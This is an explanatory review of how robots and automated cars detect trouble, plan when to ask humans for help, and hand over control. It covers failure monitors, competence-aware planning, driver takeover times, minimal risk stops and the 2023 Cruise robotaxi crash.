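| Five robot tasks, stricter thresholds | 16% of successful runs | 28% |
| Simulated driving, three networks | Under 5% of frames | 50.3%, 27.5% and 28.7% |
| Real driving, 308 takeovers | 2.3% of ordinary driving windows | 66.9% |
| Real driving, limited false alarms | 1 per hour | 72% |

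The false-alarm rates are not comparable. The driving simulator runs at 20 steps a second, so a monitor that wrongly flagged 5 percent of steps would average one false alarm a second, though these would probably come in clusters. No operator could respond to alarms at that rate. The BATON limit of one false alarm an hour is much closer to what a driver might accept, and at that limit the best model missed nearly three-quarters of takeovers. Drivers also take over for reasons other than danger, so some of these misses would have been harmless.

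The simulated driving results also somewhat overstate the monitor's performance, because Liang and colleagues chose the thresholds using the test routes. With thresholds fixed beforehand, their monitor missed 56 percent of failures on one network. A simpler check of whether the network's plans and controls stayed consistent from moment to moment missed 40 percent.

Römer and colleagues can guarantee a limit on false alarms in familiar conditions, but not on missed failures, because that would require data on failures. The false-alarm guarantee does not cover the sensitive thresholds that caught 91 percent of failures. Warnings may also come too late to be useful. Among the takeovers that the monitor detected in the study of 308, the median warning came one second ahead.

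### Surprise as a trigger for self-assessment

A robot with more time can respond to an unexpected event by working out whether it can still finish the task. In *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment*, a wheeled robot predicts its position for each moment of a drive and compares the prediction with its actual position. It does this with a surprise index, which adds up the probabilities of all outcomes less likely than the observed one. The index is near 1 for an expected position and near 0 for a very surprising one. If the predictions follow a bell curve, a position two standard deviations from the expected one scores about 0.05.

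When the surprise index falls below a threshold, the robot simulates the rest of its task ten times and estimates its chance of finishing within 60 seconds of driving. It reports this estimate to a supervisor, who decides whether to take control. Checking the index took about 0.003 seconds each time, and each reassessment took about 46 seconds. A higher threshold made the robot's estimates more accurate but used more computing time.

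In laboratory tests, the index was lower when sandbags or a cardboard box appeared without warning than when the robot already knew about the sandbags. In the only human demonstration, the supervisor was the study's first author, so there is little evidence yet on whether the reports improve other people's decisions. A delay of 46 seconds may be acceptable for a search robot that can stand still, but not for a car in traffic. The method also misses any danger that does not affect the variables it tracks.

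### When the guarantee fails

The ranking argument behind conformal prediction assumes that new situations resemble the calibration examples, which nobody can ensure in the open world. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) adds that the assumption is less plausible for sequences of decisions, where each action affects what the machine encounters next. Ren and colleagues dealt with this by calibrating on whole sequences, but new sequences still have to resemble those used for calibration.

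In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) took a failure detector calibrated on ordinary runs and exposed it to clutter, different lighting, new objects and reworded instructions. Adding deliberately altered runs to its training and calibration data improved its F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures caught. With one model on a real robot arm, the score rose from 0.41 to 0.54, but most of the runs failed, so flagging every run would have scored 0.73. With a second model, the improved detector scored 0.81, only slightly better than the 0.77 for flagging every run.

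Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee allows some confident errors. If the robot in the microwave example gives the metal bowl a confidence of 0.85, the metal bowl is the only option in the set and the robot puts it in the microwave without asking. Because a confident error produces no request for help, people may not know about it until the harm occurs. In Austin, by contrast, investigators could examine the question that had received a wrong answer.

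One proposed response is to keep recalibrating. Liu and colleagues add each expert correction to the robot's memory. Because this changes the robot's behaviour, they use new practice runs to reset the threshold after every update. This works only if the runs include the new conditions. If people check only the cases in which the machine asked for help, the data will not include its confident errors. Human feedback can also reveal distinctions missing from the machine's model, and *An Introspective Approach for Competence-Aware Autonomy* develops this approach for planning systems.

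Another approach is to add an independent monitor. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) explains that several researchers propose a separate safety monitor because it may be very hard to demonstrate that a driving system's failure rate is as low as one in a million. The results from Advani and colleagues suggest that an outside monitor can work without access to the network's internal data. However, a monitor that uses the same cameras as the driving system may fail in the same conditions. A monitor that is itself a neural network also needs its own safety case, which is why *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* leaves such detectors out. How far ahead a monitor predicts also matters. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026), a monitor that predicted one step ahead reacted too late, while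 one that predicted six steps ahead wrongly rejected 11 percent of safe behaviour.

The remaining option is for a person to watch and step in without waiting for a request. Yuan and colleagues compared this with their own system, which requests help, on two real robot tasks. People who intervened whenever they saw fit did so for 10 percent of the steps in one task and 6 percent in the other, compared with 6 and 5 percent for the system. A third method, which requested help whenever several copies of the robot's model disagreed, needed it for 16 and 26 percent. The people who intervened at will could catch errors that would never have triggered a request, but they had to watch every run from start to finish.

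## Planning around the help a human can give

A robot with a monitor asks for help when it is in difficulty or about to be. By then, the only operator may be busy, tired or unable to help. A robot that predicts how people will respond can plan ahead, for instance by taking a longer route with fewer places where it needs a person. Zilberstein's type II systems plan this way, and *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) gives a detailed version. For every step of a task, its competence-aware system chooses both an action and the level of autonomy for carrying it out.

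### Three models in one planner

The planner combines three models. The domain model describes the task as a Markov decision process with costs in place of rewards, where the aim is to reach a goal at the lowest expected total cost. The autonomy model contains the levels of autonomy, the cost of using each one, and a function κ (kappa) that specifies which levels the machine may use for each action in each state. The human feedback model contains the machine's predictions about the person: the probability of each response (λ, lambda), the cost of the person's effort, and the state the machine will end up in if the person takes control (τ, tau).

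Approval and disapproval are answers to a request at the verified level. An override, such as braking or taking the wheel, interrupts the machine at the supervised level. If T(s, a, s′) is the chance that action a takes the machine from state s to state s′ when it acts alone, the four levels work as follows:

| Level | What the person does | Chance of reaching s′ |
|---|---|---|
| No autonomy | Carries out the action | τ(s, a, s′) |
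| Verified | Approves or disapproves beforehand | λ(approval) × T(s, a, s′), plus λ(disapproval) if s′ = s |
| Supervised | Watches and may override | λ(no signal) × T(s, a, s′) + λ(override) × τ(s, a, s′) |
| Full | Nothing | T(s, a, s′) |

If the person approves an action, it may succeed or fail as it would have anyway. If they disapprove, the machine stays where it was, and if they override the machine, it goes where they steer it.

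### One road crossing at four levels

In one simulation, Basich and colleagues used a robot that delivers packages around a campus and has to cross roads. Suppose it is waiting at a crossing in light traffic. If it crosses alone, it reaches the far side 98 percent of the time and otherwise stalls in the road. The crossing itself carries a penalty of 1, and rescuing the robot from the road carries a penalty of 200. A person who takes control always gets the robot across. The person approves 80 percent of requests and overrides 10 percent of supervised crossings.

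These figures are invented, except for the costs of human help, which come from a driving simulation in *Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2022), a longer account of the model. Manual control costs 10, a request for approval costs 2 and supervision costs 1. A disapproval adds 3 and an override adds 10. If the person disapproves, the robot has to do something else, and in this example it hands the crossing to the person.

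- **No autonomy:** 1 + 10 = 11
- **Verified:** 1 + 2 + 0.8 × (0.02 × 200) + 0.2 × (3 + 11) = 9
- **Supervised:** 1 + 1 + 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × (0.02 × 200) = 6.6
- **Full:** 1 + 0.02 × 200 = 5

| Level | Reaches the far side | Stalls in the road | Stays at the kerb | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No autonomy | 100% | 0% | 0% | 11.0 |
| Verified | 78.4% | 1.6% | 20% | 9.0 |
| Supervised | 98.2% | 1.8% | 0% | 6.6 |
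| Full | 98% | 2% | 0% | 5.0 |

Full autonomy has the lowest cost here. If heavier traffic raised the chance of a stall above 5 percent, manual control would have the lowest cost. Supervision would not have the lowest cost in either case, because its cost is a weighted average of the other two costs, plus 1 for the supervisor's time. In the delivery simulation, the robot also came to use only full autonomy and manual control. It requested approval for 45.8 percent of its actions on the first run, but by the 150th run it used full autonomy for 87.5 percent and manual control for the rest. Basich and colleagues attributed this to the costs in that simulation and did not expect it everywhere.

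The formula for supervision also leaves out much of a good supervisor's usefulness, which comes from watching the traffic and trying to stop only the dangerous crossings. It applies the same T to every crossing the supervisor allows, so those crossings are as likely to fail as any others in that state. If the supervisor overrode exactly the 2 percent of crossings that would have ended in a stall, there would be no stalls and the expected cost would be 1 + 1 + 0.02 × 10 = 2.2, the lowest of all. The planner can represent such selective overrides only if its states include what the supervisor sees, such as a fast car coming round the bend.

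### What competence measures

To define competence exactly, Basich and colleagues assume that the machine knows how likely each human response is. In the reward version that Mahmud and colleagues use, the definition is

χ(s, a) = the level l that maximises q*(s, (a, l); λ)

Here q* is the expected total reward from taking action a at level l and then following the best plan, given the distribution of human feedback, λ. The original version minimises cost instead. In the crossing example, the robot's competence is full autonomy.

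Competence depends on both the person and the machine. If a nervous supervisor overrode 60 percent of the crossings instead of 10 percent, the cost of the supervised level would rise from 6.6 to 9.6, even though the robot's own abilities had not changed. Basich and colleagues accept that a person who misunderstands the machine can lower its competence. A person who trusts the machine too much can raise it, by overriding less and permitting higher levels of autonomy.

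### Legal limits and other constraints

Legal limits can be represented in the planner through κ, the function that specifies the permitted levels of autonomy. If the law requires a person to supervise every road crossing, κ excludes full autonomy for that action. The robot in the example would then choose the supervised level, which would raise the expected cost by 1.6, to 6.6, and reduce stalls only from 2 to 1.8 percent, though an attentive supervisor would do better than the formula implies.

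In *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* (2020), the planner may never choose a level of autonomy that κ rules out, however large the benefit. If κ only imposed a penalty, a large enough reward could outweigh it.

Basich and colleagues (2022) give examples of four kinds of limit. A legal limit may stop a car from driving itself in a school zone, and a technical one may do so in snow that interferes with its sensors. An ethical limit may forbid the car from handing control to a drowsy driver. Tentative limits apply while the machine is new, and people can relax them later. In a simulation of a car overtaking a parked vehicle, the car at first needed approval or manual control to enter the oncoming lane. Once in that lane, it could no longer safely stop to wait for an answer, so only supervised autonomy and manual control were permitted.

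Limits on a machine's autonomy can also leave it unable to finish its task. If it may act only with approval and the person always refuses, it never proceeds. Basich and colleagues avoid this by including a level of autonomy at which a person can always complete the task, possibly at a high cost. This assumes that a capable person is always available.

### Permission to try a new level

Designers rarely know a machine's competence in advance. If they set tight limits on its autonomy, it may keep asking for help it does not need, and if they set loose ones, it may act alone where it should not. Basich and colleagues recommend tight limits where failure would be serious, such as near pedestrians, and looser ones elsewhere.

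The machine then learns from the person's responses through gated exploration. It can consider a level next to one it already uses, and is more likely to pick one that it expects to be efficient. If κ does not permit that level, the machine has to ask the person before trying it. For example, a car that drivers rarely override in clear weather and light traffic might ask to overtake without supervision in those conditions. κ expands to include that level only if the driver agrees.

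Basich and colleagues proved that, under this procedure, a machine that starts with only levels of autonomy the person would allow will never use one the person wouldn't allow. They call this "level-safety". The person may still be wrong about which levels to allow.

They also proved that the system eventually uses the best level for every action in every state, under these assumptions:

1. The person responds consistently to the same situation, apart from occasional errors, and the probabilities of their responses stay fixed.
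2. The machine keeps encountering every combination of state and action.
3. The person would permit the best level and every level on some path to it from the starting level.

The result holds as the number of responses grows without limit, so it can't be used to predict when the machine will be ready. It is also harder to apply in the open world, where rare situations provide little feedback. In the delivery simulation, after about 275 responses, a robot that repeated one trip used the best level in nearly all the states it could still reach, but in only about 90 percent of all states. With random trips, it used the best level in close to 100 percent of all states after about 375 responses.

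In 2022, Basich and colleagues tested the system with four simulated people. Three gave the correct response 80, 90 and 100 percent of the time, and the fourth started at 60 percent and improved. The system reached the best level in every reachable state with all four, but needed about twice as many responses from the person who stayed at 80 percent. The simulated car, which drove on a map of Amherst, Massachusetts, also learned to avoid the town centre and the university, where pedestrians, blocked views and single-lane roads would have required more help.

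### When feedback looks random

Consistent feedback can seem random when a robot's model lacks the relevant information. Suppose a robot can push doors open but cannot pull them, and its model does not record which kind a door is. A person who approves every push door and refuses every pull door is consistent, but the robot gets different answers for doors that are identical in its model, so it may ask for help with all of them.

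Basich and colleagues propose a remedy called iterative state space refinement. The program looks for states in which it cannot predict any response with confidence. It then searches sensor data not yet used by the planner to find a feature that would separate the responses, such as a vehicle waiting behind the car. If the feature improves predictions on feedback set aside for testing, the program adds it to the model.

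In simulated overtaking, this let the car use the best level in all or nearly all the states it visited, after fewer than 50 responses from each of three simulated drivers. Without it, the car learned to leave the driving to the person in a large share of possible situations.

One of the three drivers took over from a car that was waiting too long, because another vehicle was queueing behind it. Basich and colleagues note that a driver under such social pressure may override safe behaviour. Refinement helps the machine predict such an override, but not determine whether the driver is right.

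Human overrides can be hard to predict. Basich and colleagues compared two safety drivers' overrides of a real prototype car with 11 features in the car's model. The strongest correlation had a magnitude of 0.55, most were much weaker, and the pattern differed between the drivers. *An Introspective Approach for Competence-Aware Autonomy* adds that people sometimes respond to what they expect the machine to do next instead of what it is doing now.

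### Operators who tire or differ in skill

The convergence proof assumes that a person's responses follow a fixed pattern. Basich (2020), in *Competence-Aware Systems for Long-Term Autonomy*, pointed out that this assumption fails for a fleet of vehicles, because each vehicle may have a different person giving feedback.

*Shared Autonomy Systems with Stochastic Operator Models* (Costen, Rigter and colleagues, 2022) argues more broadly that the competence-aware system treats the human driver as perfect, assuming that handing over control always restores safety. Real operators get tired and differ in skill, and the machine usually cannot observe either directly.

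In the stochastic-operator model, each operator has a hidden state, such as alert or tired, which can change at random. The system estimates the probability of each state and updates it based on the results of the operator's work. At every step, the system chooses who should be in control.

In one example, a drone has to take a good photograph at each of four places. An alert operator succeeds 90 percent of the time, a tired one 30 percent and the software 60 percent. The operator is therefore the better choice for the next photograph only if they are more than 50 percent likely to be alert.

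Suppose the system puts that chance at 80 percent. The operator's expected success rate is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 78 percent, so the operator takes the photograph, and it turns out badly. An alert operator would take a bad photograph 10 percent of the time and a tired one 70 percent, so the new chance that the operator is alert is

(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 36 percent

The operator's expected success rate is now about 52 percent, and the software should take the next photograph.

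In 2,000 simulated missions, the drone used less petrol with this method than with a model that assumed the operator would tire after a fixed number of tasks. The advantage was much larger when the operator tired sooner than both models expected, because the stochastic-operator model could learn from the bad photographs. Costen and colleagues also tested the method on the computer game Angry Birds, with two programs of different ability in place of the human. The method did better than a model of an average player when the player's skill was uncertain, and about as well when the skill was almost certain in advance.

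### Adding context to competence

At each step, the stochastic-operator model can only choose whether to give an operator full control. It also works out each operator's way of doing the task separately before choosing between them. Mahmud and colleagues answered the criticism with a contextual competence-aware system, which keeps the four levels but adds the operators' states to the planner. These can include whether an operator is busy, tired or on a poor connection, and general conditions such as the weather and the demand from other vehicles. The planner also predicts how these will change, so it can try to reach a difficult place when the right person is free.

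Their example with the icy route shows the difference. The icy route is worth 100 points and the normal one 10. At the start of each trip, either an expert or an apprentice is available, with equal probability, and only the expert can cross the ice reliably.

- **The contextual model** checks who is available. With an expert, the robot drives to the ice and hands over there, for 100 points. With an apprentice, it takes the normal route, for 10. The average is 55 points.
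- **The stochastic-operator model** also averages 55, but uses more of the expert's time. The robot's best route alone leads to the 10-point destination, so the expert has to take over before the routes divide, although the robot could have driven to the edge of the ice itself.
- **The original competence-aware system** cannot tell the two people apart. It sees an operator who succeeds on ice about half the time, so it always takes the normal route, for 10 points.

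The last result depends on the ban on entering the water, because a 50% chance of 100 points has a higher expected value than a certain 10 points.

### Results in simulation

Mahmud and colleagues tested their model on a version of the drone task in which one operator helps several drones and may be available, partly available or busy. The human cost includes the help that the other drones miss. All the models could observe the operator's state except the original competence-aware system, which does not represent it.

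| Planner | Task reward | Human cost | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human operator only | 263 | 241 | 22 |
| Operator or software chosen at random | 211 | 162 | 49 |
| Stochastic-operator model | 286 | 178 | 107 |
| Stochastic-operator model that counts human cost | 228 | 52 | 175 |
| Original competence-aware system | 260 | 144 | 116 |
| Contextual competence-aware system | 213 | 24 | 188 |

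The contextual model had the highest total score because it asked for much less help, although its task reward was 18 percent lower than the original system's. The ranking therefore depends on the size of the penalty for using the operator's time. If the penalty had been less than about 40 percent as large and the plans had stayed the same, the original system would have scored higher than the contextual model. The stochastic-operator model had the highest task reward because it planned without this penalty and used a lot of human help.

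The second test used a delivery car with two remote operators. One had a reliable connection but was sometimes busy. The other was always available but had a connection that could become unstable, and gave consistent answers only 70 to 80 percent of the time. The car had to hand over control in school and pedestrian zones. The contextual model had the lowest average cost on all eight routes, 1 to 19 percent below the original system. On the route with the smallest gain, the difference was well within the normal variation between trips. The original system contacted the operators about twice as often as the contextual model.

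Neither test measured safety separately. The worst outcome in the drone task was a poor photograph or wasted fuel, and the delivery results combine penalties for driving and for human involvement in one number. A planner could lower that number while causing more accidents if it saved enough operator time and the designers had set the penalty for an accident too low. The operators were also simulated, and the contextual model always had access to their true state.

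The safety of the refinement method depends partly on assumptions. Basich and colleagues assume that the person understands the machine well enough to prevent any action it cannot perform. They also leave out the handover, which in practice can take time and go wrong.

### Attention, advice and tests with people

Later researchers model operators more realistically. *Multi-Robot Allocation of Assistance from a Shared Uncertain Operator* (Costen, Gautier and colleagues) considers several robots that share one person, whose attention and skill the robots cannot observe. *A Conceptual Framework for Shared Autonomy* (Shekhar, Jeanpierre and Mouaddib, 2026) includes the person's engagement in the plan, so that the machine can consider how a request now will affect the person's attention later.

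The same three researchers developed the idea in *From Proposal to Execution* (2026). Their planner distinguishes the action the machine proposes from the action that follows, which depends on whether a person evaluates the proposal and accepts it. The chance of acceptance can vary with the person's attention.

In their main example, a person and a robot can cross one of three bridges. The person pays little attention to later rewards, and would choose a safe bridge worth 16.6 points. The robot would choose another, worth about 120. The third bridge is worth about 132 if the person crosses it, because it is easier for the person than for the robot, but most of the reward comes later. The robot can suggest the third bridge, but if the person rejects the advice, they will take the safe one. If ρ is the chance of acceptance, the advice is worth

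132ρ + 16.6(1 − ρ)

The advice is worth more than the robot's 120 points only when ρ, the probability that the person accepts, is at least 0.90. It is worth 126 points with an attentive person who accepts 95 percent of the time, but only 40 with an inattentive person who accepts 20 percent of the time. The calculation values later rewards differently depending on whether the person accepts, but using the robot's valuation throughout would lower the threshold only to about 0.89.

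Shekhar and colleagues also ran the planner in a small grid world. At one position, the best advice changed as the person became more attentive, because they were more likely to accept a difficult route and carry it out well. The acceptance probabilities came from a formula rather than real people, and the planner could observe attention directly.

In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) tested a related idea with 20 people. Their program learns from past missions to predict how much progress a robot will make both alone and after human help. It tends to ask when it predicts little progress alone and a lot with help. They trained it on 134 simulated missions and then used it on a four-legged Boston Dynamics robot exploring outdoors. Each participant supervised the robot for three ten-minute sessions while checking the labels on objects it had detected.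 In one session, the robot sent no alerts. In another, a fixed rule triggered an alert when the robot had barely moved for 12 seconds or had explored nothing new for 10.

| Measure (average) | No alerts | Fixed rule | Learned requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Alerts per session | None | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by useful help | None | 47% | 63% |
| Workload score (lower is better) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

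The robot explored 14 percent more and interrupted people less with learned requests than with the fixed rule. Participants did not trust it more, and it did not clearly resume faster after an alert.

The field test measured the combined benefit of predicting the person's help and the robot's own progress, but Jiang and colleagues separated the two in simulation. Adding predictions of human help increased the area explored by only 0.5 percent with simulated novices and 3 percent with simulated experts. The predictions had a larger effect on the timing of requests. In the ten seconds after an alert, the robot explored 12.0 square metres instead of 8.1 with novices, and 15.0 instead of 11.2 with experts. The study measured exploration and workload, not collisions or damage, and most field-test participants were novices.

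## Transferring control and staying safe until a human responds

Even when a planner picks the right moment and the right person, the vehicle may be moving while that person takes control. At 100 km/h, a car covers 28 metres every second.

### One handover, step by step

Suppose a Level 3 car is driving itself on a motorway while its driver reads messages on a phone. In 16 seconds the car will reach roadworks with no lane markings, which its software cannot handle.

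| Step | What has to happen | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The car detects the roadworks and alerts the driver | It detects them too late or not at all |
| Noticing | The driver looks up | The driver is asleep, or mistakes the alert for a phone notification |
| Understanding the scene | The driver works out where the lane goes and what nearby vehicles are doing | The driver looks at the roadworks and misses a motorcycle alongside |
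| Taking control | The driver puts down the phone, finds the wheel and pedals, and steers or brakes | The driver steers too sharply, or thinks the car is still steering |
| Stable outcome | The driver settles at a safe speed and position | The driver loses control after the car has stopped helping |

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) describe a similar sequence in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*. Their "time budget" is the time between the request and the point where the automation reaches its limit, here 16 seconds. A delay at one step leaves less time for the rest, so a driver who notices the request late may take the wheel without looking much first.

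### Live states, dead ends and strong systems

While the machine waits for a human to respond, it has to avoid dead ends. Zilberstein calls a state live if the machine can still reach its goal from there, with human help if necessary. A Mars rover waiting in safe mode with a charged battery is in a live state, but if it drains the battery and cannot recharge, it is in a dead end.

A strong type II system always maintains a safe state, as long as the human eventually acts. Zilberstein calls other type II systems weak. He suggests that a strong system could cope with human mistakes and delays by overriding human actions that lead to dead ends and taking idle actions that give the person more time.

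Idling safely and overriding the human are both harder for a car than for a rover. A rover can idle by standing still, but a car at 100 km/h has to slow down first, which may be dangerous. To override a driver safely, the car has to recognise a dead end better than the driver does, but it may have asked for help because it did not understand the scene.

The guarantee holds only under a particular model of human behaviour. Under a model in which every driver responds within 10 seconds, a car that always asks 10 seconds ahead is strong, but the guarantee does not cover a driver who has fainted. A type I system, which plans as if it were alone, cannot guarantee a live state through its own planning, though its designers may be able to prove from outside that it will maintain one.

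### Planning the handover

*Hierarchical Approach to Transfer of Control in Semi-Autonomous Systems* (Wray, Pineda and Zilberstein, 2016) describes a two-level planner. The upper level chooses the route, and the lower level manages each handover second by second.

In the route planner, a state records who is in control as well as where the car is. Each action includes a choice of who should be in control next. When the planner tries to change the driver, the chance of reaching place s′ with actor x in control is

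T(s, a, s′) × ρ(x)

T is the chance that action a by the current driver gets the car to s′, and ρ (rho) is the chance that the attempted handover leaves x in control. Because a handover can fail, the car may still be in control when it reaches a road it cannot drive. In the model, a state is live only if whoever is in control can drive there. Under the model's assumptions, the human can drive everywhere and the car only on some roads.

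The lower level supplies ρ. It is a partially observable Markov decision process, a version of the model in which the machine has to estimate the true state from imperfect observations. The state consists of the time left, the last message sent and the driver's condition, which the car estimates from noisy sensors. At each moment the car can send another message or abort. Messages can become more insistent, but the planner also factors in how much they annoy the driver.

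Wray and colleagues solve this smaller problem in advance for various situations and give the results to the route planner. The planner can then avoid a road that would require a handover from a busy driver within a few seconds. They tested the approach on road data from 10 cities and showed that the combined model provides the guarantees they required. These guarantees depend on the assumption that the car can always abort a handover safely, for example by pulling over.

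### Putting safety before cost

Lexicographic planning ranks objectives such as risk, time and effort instead of adding them into one score. It uses a lower-ranked objective only to choose between plans that tie on the higher-ranked ones. Zilberstein proposed ranking preserving live states first and minimizing the cost of reaching the goal second. A car often cannot plan its whole trip before setting off, but Zilberstein expected that a fairly small partial plan could cover safety completely even if it did not yet reach the goal.

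The method comes from Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015), in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*. The planner first calculates Q₁(s, a), the value of each action for the most important objective. It keeps only the actions that satisfy

best Q₁(s, ·) − Q₁(s, a) ≤ η

and then uses the next objective to choose among those. If η is zero, only actions that tie for first place survive. Exact ties are rare when the values are estimates of risk, so a strict ranking could send a car on an hour's detour to avoid a one-in-a-billion danger.

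A positive η, called slack, prevents this. The designer chooses δ, the total acceptable loss on the first objective, and the planner sets η = (1 − γ)δ, where γ is the discount factor. Giving up η at every step leads to a total loss of η + γη + γ²η and so on, which sums to δ. With γ = 0.99, each decision can give up one hundredth of δ.

The ranking can also depend on the state. In an example from Wray and colleagues, when the driver is tired, the car favors roads it can drive by itself and won't accept more manual driving to save time. When the driver is alert, it puts travel time first but may take a slightly slower route that needs less manual driving.

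### Alert again or stop?

In the roadworks example, suppose that pulling onto the hard shoulder takes 8 seconds and that the car allows 4 seconds for a response to each alert. The car's software starts by assuming an 80 percent chance that the driver is awake. An awake driver responds to any one alert 80 percent of the time, and a sleeping driver 10 percent of the time. All the figures in this example are invented.

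The driver does not respond to the first alert. The chance that they are awake is now

(0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 47 percent

so the chance of a response to a second alert is 0.47 × 0.8 + 0.53 × 0.1 = 43 percent. If that alert also fails, the chance of a response to a third is only 22 percent.

Suppose next that a driver who takes over in time crashes 5 times in 10,000, a stop on the shoulder leads to a crash 10 times in 10,000, and a stop in the traffic lane leads to a crash 200 times in 10,000. The last figure rises to 220 if the car waits another 4 seconds and has to brake harder.

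| Situation | Crashes per 10,000 if the car alerts again | Crashes per 10,000 if it stops now |
|---|---|---|
| 12 seconds left, shoulder available | 8 | 10 |
| 8 seconds left, shoulder available | 174 | 10 |
| 8 seconds left, no shoulder | 174 | 200 |

With 12 seconds left, the car should alert the driver again, because it can still reach the shoulder if they do not respond. With 8 seconds left, it should pull over at once, since another alert would use up the time it needs to reach the shoulder. Alerting again would be safer only if the driver were about 98 percent likely to respond. If there is no shoulder, a third alert is better than stopping, even though the driver will probably not respond.

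In all three cases, the safest action is clear. If hurried takeovers led to 20 crashes in 10,000 instead of 5, the second alert would carry a risk of about 14 in 10,000, compared with 10 for stopping. A planner that put safety first with no slack would then stop. If it allowed a slack of 5 in 10,000 for this decision, both actions would be acceptable, and it would alert the driver again because the trip might then continue.

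### How long drivers take

Zhang and colleagues combined 520 average takeover times, measured under different conditions in 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The mean of these averages was 2.72 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.45 and a range from 0.69 to 19.79. The mean was 2.80 seconds for automation at Level 3 and above, and 2.14 seconds at Level 2. The longest average came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, in which drivers had little reason to hurry.

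Comparisons within studies give a better idea of what slows drivers down:

| Change in conditions | Effect on average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 seconds |
| Having eyes closed beforehand, instead of staying alert with no other task | +1.19 seconds |
| Doing a visual task without holding a device | +0.29 seconds |
| Having a longer time budget | +1.35 seconds |
| Taking over for the second time instead of the first | −1.00 second |
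| Receiving an audible or vibrating request instead of a purely visual one | −1.41 seconds |

The figures for closed eyes and for the type of request each come from five or fewer studies. Holding a phone seems to matter more than looking away from the road, probably because the driver has to put the phone down.

The standard deviation of 1.45 seconds describes differences between the averages, not between individual drivers. Martens and Zhang (2020) point out in the slides *Transition from automated to manual driving* that individual times could have been much longer, and that collisions are outliers in the distribution. Conditions with slower averages also had more variation between drivers. Nearly all the studies used simulators, and only five used real cars. Drivers were one second faster on their second attempt, which suggests that practice or expectation helps. A driver who has not had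 a request for months may therefore take longer than these averages.

UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems, gives drivers more time than these averages. If the driver does not respond, the car must wait at least 10 seconds after the request starts before beginning a controlled stop, unless there is a severe failure. Ten seconds is more than three times the average for Level 3 and above. But the averages do not show how many drivers need more than 10 seconds, and those drivers depend on the stop being safe.

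### Regaining the wheel and regaining awareness

Takeover time ends when the driver first brakes, steers or presses a button, but none of these actions shows that the driver understands the traffic. A review of 11 studies, summarised by Zhang and colleagues, found that drivers given more time took over later but did so better. It concluded that a fully distracted driver needs at least 7 seconds to take over successfully, although the average driver touches the controls much sooner. Another review, of 17 studies, considered 10 seconds adequate but noted that the driver's condition and the situation mattered.

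Zilberstein cites research showing that drivers who do not scan a curve about 5 to 8 seconds before they reach it fail to slow down enough. If a curve begins 10 seconds after a takeover request, a driver who looks up after 6 seconds has only 4 seconds to study the road. That driver could have both hands on the wheel well before the curve and still take it too fast.

A short takeover time can be a bad sign. Drivers in the studies responded faster in urgent situations, but a driver who reacts quickly to an alarm may brake or swerve before checking the next lane. An experiment that measures only how soon the driver first moves the controls would record this as a success.

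### Why stopping can be dangerous

When nobody takes over, the usual fallback is a minimal risk condition. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) explains that the SAE standard defining this term requires only a stable, stopped condition meant to reduce the risk of a crash, so the risk need not be the lowest possible, despite the name.

How safely a car can stop depends on what it can still do. In documents filed with a California regulator, the robotaxi company Cruise (2024) ranked its cars' malfunctions by how much driving ability remained. With a moderate malfunction, a car could pull over. With a partial loss of its main driving system, it would slow gradually while steering away from places such as intersections. With a total loss, it would stop quickly in its lane, which could leave it somewhere dangerous, such as in an intersection.

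A stationary car on a motorway or in a tunnel may be hit from behind. In a city, it may block an ambulance or stop traffic, as stalled robotaxis did during a blackout in San Francisco. Pulling over avoids some of these dangers, but the car has to move again to do it, and its perception of its surroundings may be wrong.

### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of an empty Cruise robotaxi in the next lane. The robotaxi braked, but hit her at about 30 km/h and ran over her. It stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. Within a tenth of a second, it started moving again to pull over, and dragged her about 6 metres at up to 12 km/h.

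The details come from an investigation that Cruise commissioned from the engineering firm Exponent and published with a longer report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. Koopman recommends assuming that both reports present Cruise as favourably as possible. Cruise later admitted giving the federal regulator a false record about the crash, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California (*Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). The technical findings still reflect badly on the car.

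Exponent traced the second movement mainly to a mistake about where the car had hit her. Just before the impact, the laser sensors used to locate collisions could detect only her raised leg, and the software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. It therefore began pulling over to the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop. The car was already in that lane, but its map had the edge of the lane in the wrong place, so the software rejected the position and kept driving.

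The car carried out its fallback procedure based on incorrect information about the scene. Its failure to recognise her as a pedestrian did not cause the movement, because the software treated any unidentified object as a pedestrian when choosing how to respond to a collision. Exponent also found no evidence of a hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed.

The car stopped the second time because its wheels were turning at different rates, which the software classified as a loss of driving ability. The software had briefly detected her legs but did not track them. According to the Quinn Emanuel report, the car might have dragged her up to 30 metres if its wheels had not slipped. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known that the car had hit something and would have investigated before driving on.

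The car was safer where it first stopped than anywhere the manoeuvre could take it. It moved without waiting for a human, so a better model of human delay would not have helped. To keep the woman under it safe, the software needed to allow for the possibility that someone was there.

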